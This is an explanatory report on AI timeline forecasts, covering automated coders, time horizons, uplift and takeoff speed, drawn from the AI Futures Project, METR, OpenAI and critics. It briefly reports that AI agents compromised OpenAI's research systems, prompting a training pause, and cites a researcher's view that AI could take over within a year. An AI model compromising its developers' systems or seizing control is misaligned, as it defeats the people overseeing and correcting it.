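AI Futures Project also estimates when the automated coder will arrive in two other ways. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder, then work out when revenue will reach that level. If the company needed 20 times today's revenue, it would take 16 months at Anthropic's recent growth of tenfold a year, or 20 months at sixfold a year, a growth rate in the middle of the range the project expects. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on prices, profit margins and how much compute a company uses to serve customers, as well as on AI capability.

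The project's original method uses METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. Suppose AI can reliably do two-hour tasks and an automated coder must do tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon then has to double ten times. At four months per doubling, that takes 40 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, it takes 26 months, and if each takes 10 percent more, it takes 64.

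There is good reason to expect doublings to get faster, because an AI that could beat people at tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. But the data cover too short a period to show whether, or how fast, doubling times are shrinking. In his research note for METR, Kwa found that changing this one assumption could move the AI Futures Model's date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks nobody has defined time horizon well enough to settle the question, and that direct estimates of uplift can narrow the range much more.

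The horizon is also getting harder to measure. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would complete 24-hour tasks about half the time. By early March she thought this was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, compared with five for a model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that measurement was becoming even harder.

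The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight because an automated coder's likely uplift is clearer than its likely revenue or time horizon. All three methods gave similar dates in August, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring because he had guessed the inputs before seeing the results. But the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge they could have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

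### How the dates have moved

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI taking over coding at the start of 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. This was faster than its authors thought most likely, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. With Lifland's inputs, the model behind the scenario gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he moved his own median to 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model.

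In December 2025, AI Futures Project's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its old one had. The project attributes most of the change to better modelling of how much partly automated research speeds up progress, and less to new evidence about AI. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was late 2029. Lifland's was 2032, with a 10 percent chance of arrival before mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance after 2085.

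About three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Time horizons had been growing faster than expected, so the forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he cut the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one. In August the dates moved only slightly earlier.

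The project also compares events with AI 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August, the figure was 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. If the ratio stays constant, the automated coder arrives at

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25)/pace

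which is March 2027 at 90 percent, August 2027 at 75 percent and October 2027 at 70 percent. This may be too early, because Lifland and Kokotajlo expect training compute and staff to grow more slowly in future.

The measures behind the average also differ widely. A critic at the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift, the measure most relevant to automation, had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level, while benchmark scores and data centre construction raised the average. Someone replied that revenue, which also reflects how useful AI is, had since passed the scenario's prediction. AI Futures Project says uplift scored badly partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's start. It also judges that AI 2027 was wrong about China, which hadn't merged its AI projects by mid-2026 as the scenario predicted.

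Since August, all of the project's forecasts have assumed that AI development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government intervention or deliberate slowdown. The milestones could therefore arrive later than forecast even if the model is right. OpenAI, for example, paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after AI agents compromised its research systems.

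### What METR's assessment changed

On November 10, five days after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, the project moved its forecasts much earlier. All of its forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

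Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (If AI caused 80 percent of a doubling, its contribution is a factor of 1.7 measured in logarithms and 1.8 as a share of the increase.) This puts the acceleration five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent, so they also tried several simpler methods.

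| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
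| Keep only the full model's simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

To get the last date, the forecasters ran the full model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs with a speed-up of about 1.7 in November 2026. Half of those runs reach a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. The date is so early partly because AI in a typical one of these runs already had the research taste of a median researcher in September. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because the speed-up in most of these runs had grown faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

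This procedure assumes that the 1.7 estimate is correct. The model gave that result less than a 4 percent chance, so either the model or the estimate may be wrong, and METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error in their model but reached no firm conclusion. The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it appears, because several rely on data from one company over the same few months. However, some of the methods leave out further acceleration from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier.

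### Other forecasters

Kwa's model for METR has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and reaches 99 percent automation of AI research around 2032. In the model, the ratio of automated to unautomated work grows 2.7-fold each time effective compute multiplies by a fixed factor. Going from 97 to 99 percent automation therefore takes about the same proportional growth in effective compute as going from 50 to 73 percent.

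A rough calculation using the midpoints of Kwa's ranges helps explain the date. AI does 37.5 percent of the work in January 2026, and effective compute has to grow about 17-fold for each 2.7-fold rise in the ratio of automated to unautomated work. Reaching 99 percent therefore requires about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At his starting pace of 13-fold a year, that would take 5.7 years, until late 2031. His simulations also include faster research as automation spreads, which makes the date earlier, and slower growth in chips and staff after 2029, which makes it later.

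Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down. In his simulations, they arrive after 2036 only if automation increases slowly as AI improves and new ideas also quickly become harder to find.

Most of the difference between Kwa's date and the newest forecasts comes from the starting point. In his formula, an uplift of 10 means 90 percent automation. If AI starts at 90 percent in November 2026 and the rest of the calculation is unchanged, it would reach 99 percent in mid-2029 at the old pace of progress, or in early 2028 at twice that pace.

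Cotra pointed out in November that a more extreme extrapolation, simply extending a compounding acceleration, would lead to superintelligence within a year. The result depends on how steeply the acceleration compounds. Suppose Anthropic now makes in six months the progress that used to take a year. Ten years' worth of progress at the old pace would take five years if the new pace held, 27 months if each year's worth took 20 percent less time than the one before, and 12 months if each took half as long as the one before. Nobody knows how many years' worth superintelligence requires, and such steep compounding becomes less plausible as ideas get harder to find.

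Others also revised their views after METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, though he would be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause.

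Surveys of experts have given much later dates. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition used. Answers also changed a lot depending on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability. Davidson's 2023 model originally gave 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

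Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, and AI experts did so to a lesser degree. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd thinks a good rule would have been to expect anything they promised within six months to take 6 to 18 months.

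### OpenAI's deadlines

In October 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). Fortune (2026) reports that the company is now aiming for March 2028 for the automated researcher, which could set its own research questions.

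On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. The company defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

According to the same announcement, people had stepped in at least once over the previous six months in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI's claim is consistent with its definition, which allows for human direction, but the step from intern to researcher consists largely of taking over this planning and decision-making.

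In September 2026, OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher was 18 months away. Under Todd's rule, it would take 18 to 54 months, and so arrive between March 2028 and March 2031, though he based the rule on much shorter predictions. AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher before March 2028, but that may be a different milestone, because OpenAI describes its automated researcher as working under human supervision.

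### From automated coder to superintelligence

In AI 2027, it takes about a year to get from automated coding to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's later model has a much wider range. Some of its runs go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration fades and AI companies need many more chips to get there. With Lifland's December 2025 inputs, the model gave a 26 percent chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 43 percent chance within three. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent in his own forecast.

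Lifland made the larger change to the three-year figure because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Building factories and designing chips take too long to affect a takeoff that lasts a few months. But if software progress stalls and takeoff takes years, AI has time to design better chips and help make more of them, which restarts progress.

Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, thinks this makes takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. In August he adjusted the model's estimates of how long it would take to get from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. He gave each run a maximum length, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years or no limit. So a simulated takeoff of 20 years has a three in four chance of being shortened to ten years or less.

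Training time has the opposite effect, because it mainly removes very fast takeoffs. Suppose a takeoff goes through four generations of AI in three months in a model where every new idea improves the AI immediately. If each generation needs at least two months of training, the same takeoff lasts at least eight months. A takeoff that would have taken five years to go through four generations hardly changes. Very fast takeoffs therefore became less likely when the project began simulating training runs in 2026. Halstead also gives each run a 25 percent chance of having a minimum length of six months, to allow for delays that the model may still be missing.

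An early automated coder need not lead to a fast takeoff, because takeoff also depends on research taste. Suppose AI would match the best human researchers' taste in 2030 at the present pace of progress. If the automated coder arrives in 2029, the gap between the two is only a year. If it arrives in 2027, the gap is three years, or about 20 months if automated coding makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast. The earlier coder still brings the superhuman researcher forward, to late 2028, but the gap between the two milestones is longer.

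Some forecasters expect an early automated coder but a slow takeoff. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected an automated coder sooner than Lifland did, but AI that dominates top experts later. A late automated coder followed by a fast takeoff would become more likely if AI's research taste is already well advanced. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests this taste, showing that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers. If that holds for the messier choices in real research, AI's taste would need little further improvement once AI could automate coding.

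### What critics dispute

A reader of the August forecast questioned whether uplift can show when AI could replace programmers. Uplift measures how much AI helps people, and a tool such as farm machinery can help enormously without being able to do anything alone. To address this, the full model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. That is plausible, but the rise in uplift can't show when AI will be able to do the last few.

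Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does far worse on real research than on benchmarks. He compares forecasts of the length of tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. He finds that estimates extending METR's time horizons are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, while those from AI 2027 are more than 110 times too long for both.

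If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would delay the forecast by only about 20 months, since 33-fold is about five doublings and each takes four months. There would be no delay if the forecaster had already allowed for the gap by requiring very long benchmark tasks, as Kokotajlo may have done by choosing tasks a year long. But Naam finds that between June and October OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than forecast, so the gap is widening. If it keeps widening, the delay will be much longer, although five months of data from one company can't show that it will.

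Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, takes back some of his earlier support for METR's findings. He had calculated that an uplift of 7 could explain most of Anthropic's acceleration, but he now finds that number implausible. Under Greenblatt's formula, it implies that Anthropic would rather lose 91 percent of its experiment compute than lose its best AI, and would also rather fire 98 percent of its researchers. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either claim.

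OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question for its November report on research acceleration. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30 percent of their team's compute, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep using the best models instead of GPT-5.2. He converts both answers into an uplift of about 1.3. With an uplift of 1.3 in November 2026, Kokotajlo's simple model would put the arrival of the automated coder in about May 2029.

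But the survey question compared new AI with older AI rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.3 times as fast, the total uplift would be 1.7 and the date would be about November 2028. Coding uplift is probably higher than uplift for research as a whole, which would make the date earlier still. The survey is still a useful check on Anthropic's polls, because people may think harder about what they would give up than about which multiple to report.

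Tadepalli also notes that Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models have largely caught up with the public models of OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that if better internal AI were already the main source of progress, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind. This is some evidence, but Google's vast compute could also explain why it caught up, and the other companies may have much better unreleased models.

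His broadest objection concerns the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, so its findings can't show whether an AI that is excellent at research would soon surpass people at everything else. In many fields, AI might need data that it can collect only by doing the work and waiting for results, which is slow. Faster AI research shouldn't change the mind of someone who already expected progress to stall at this point. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and Lifland moves his own dates later partly because he thinks data may not keep up.
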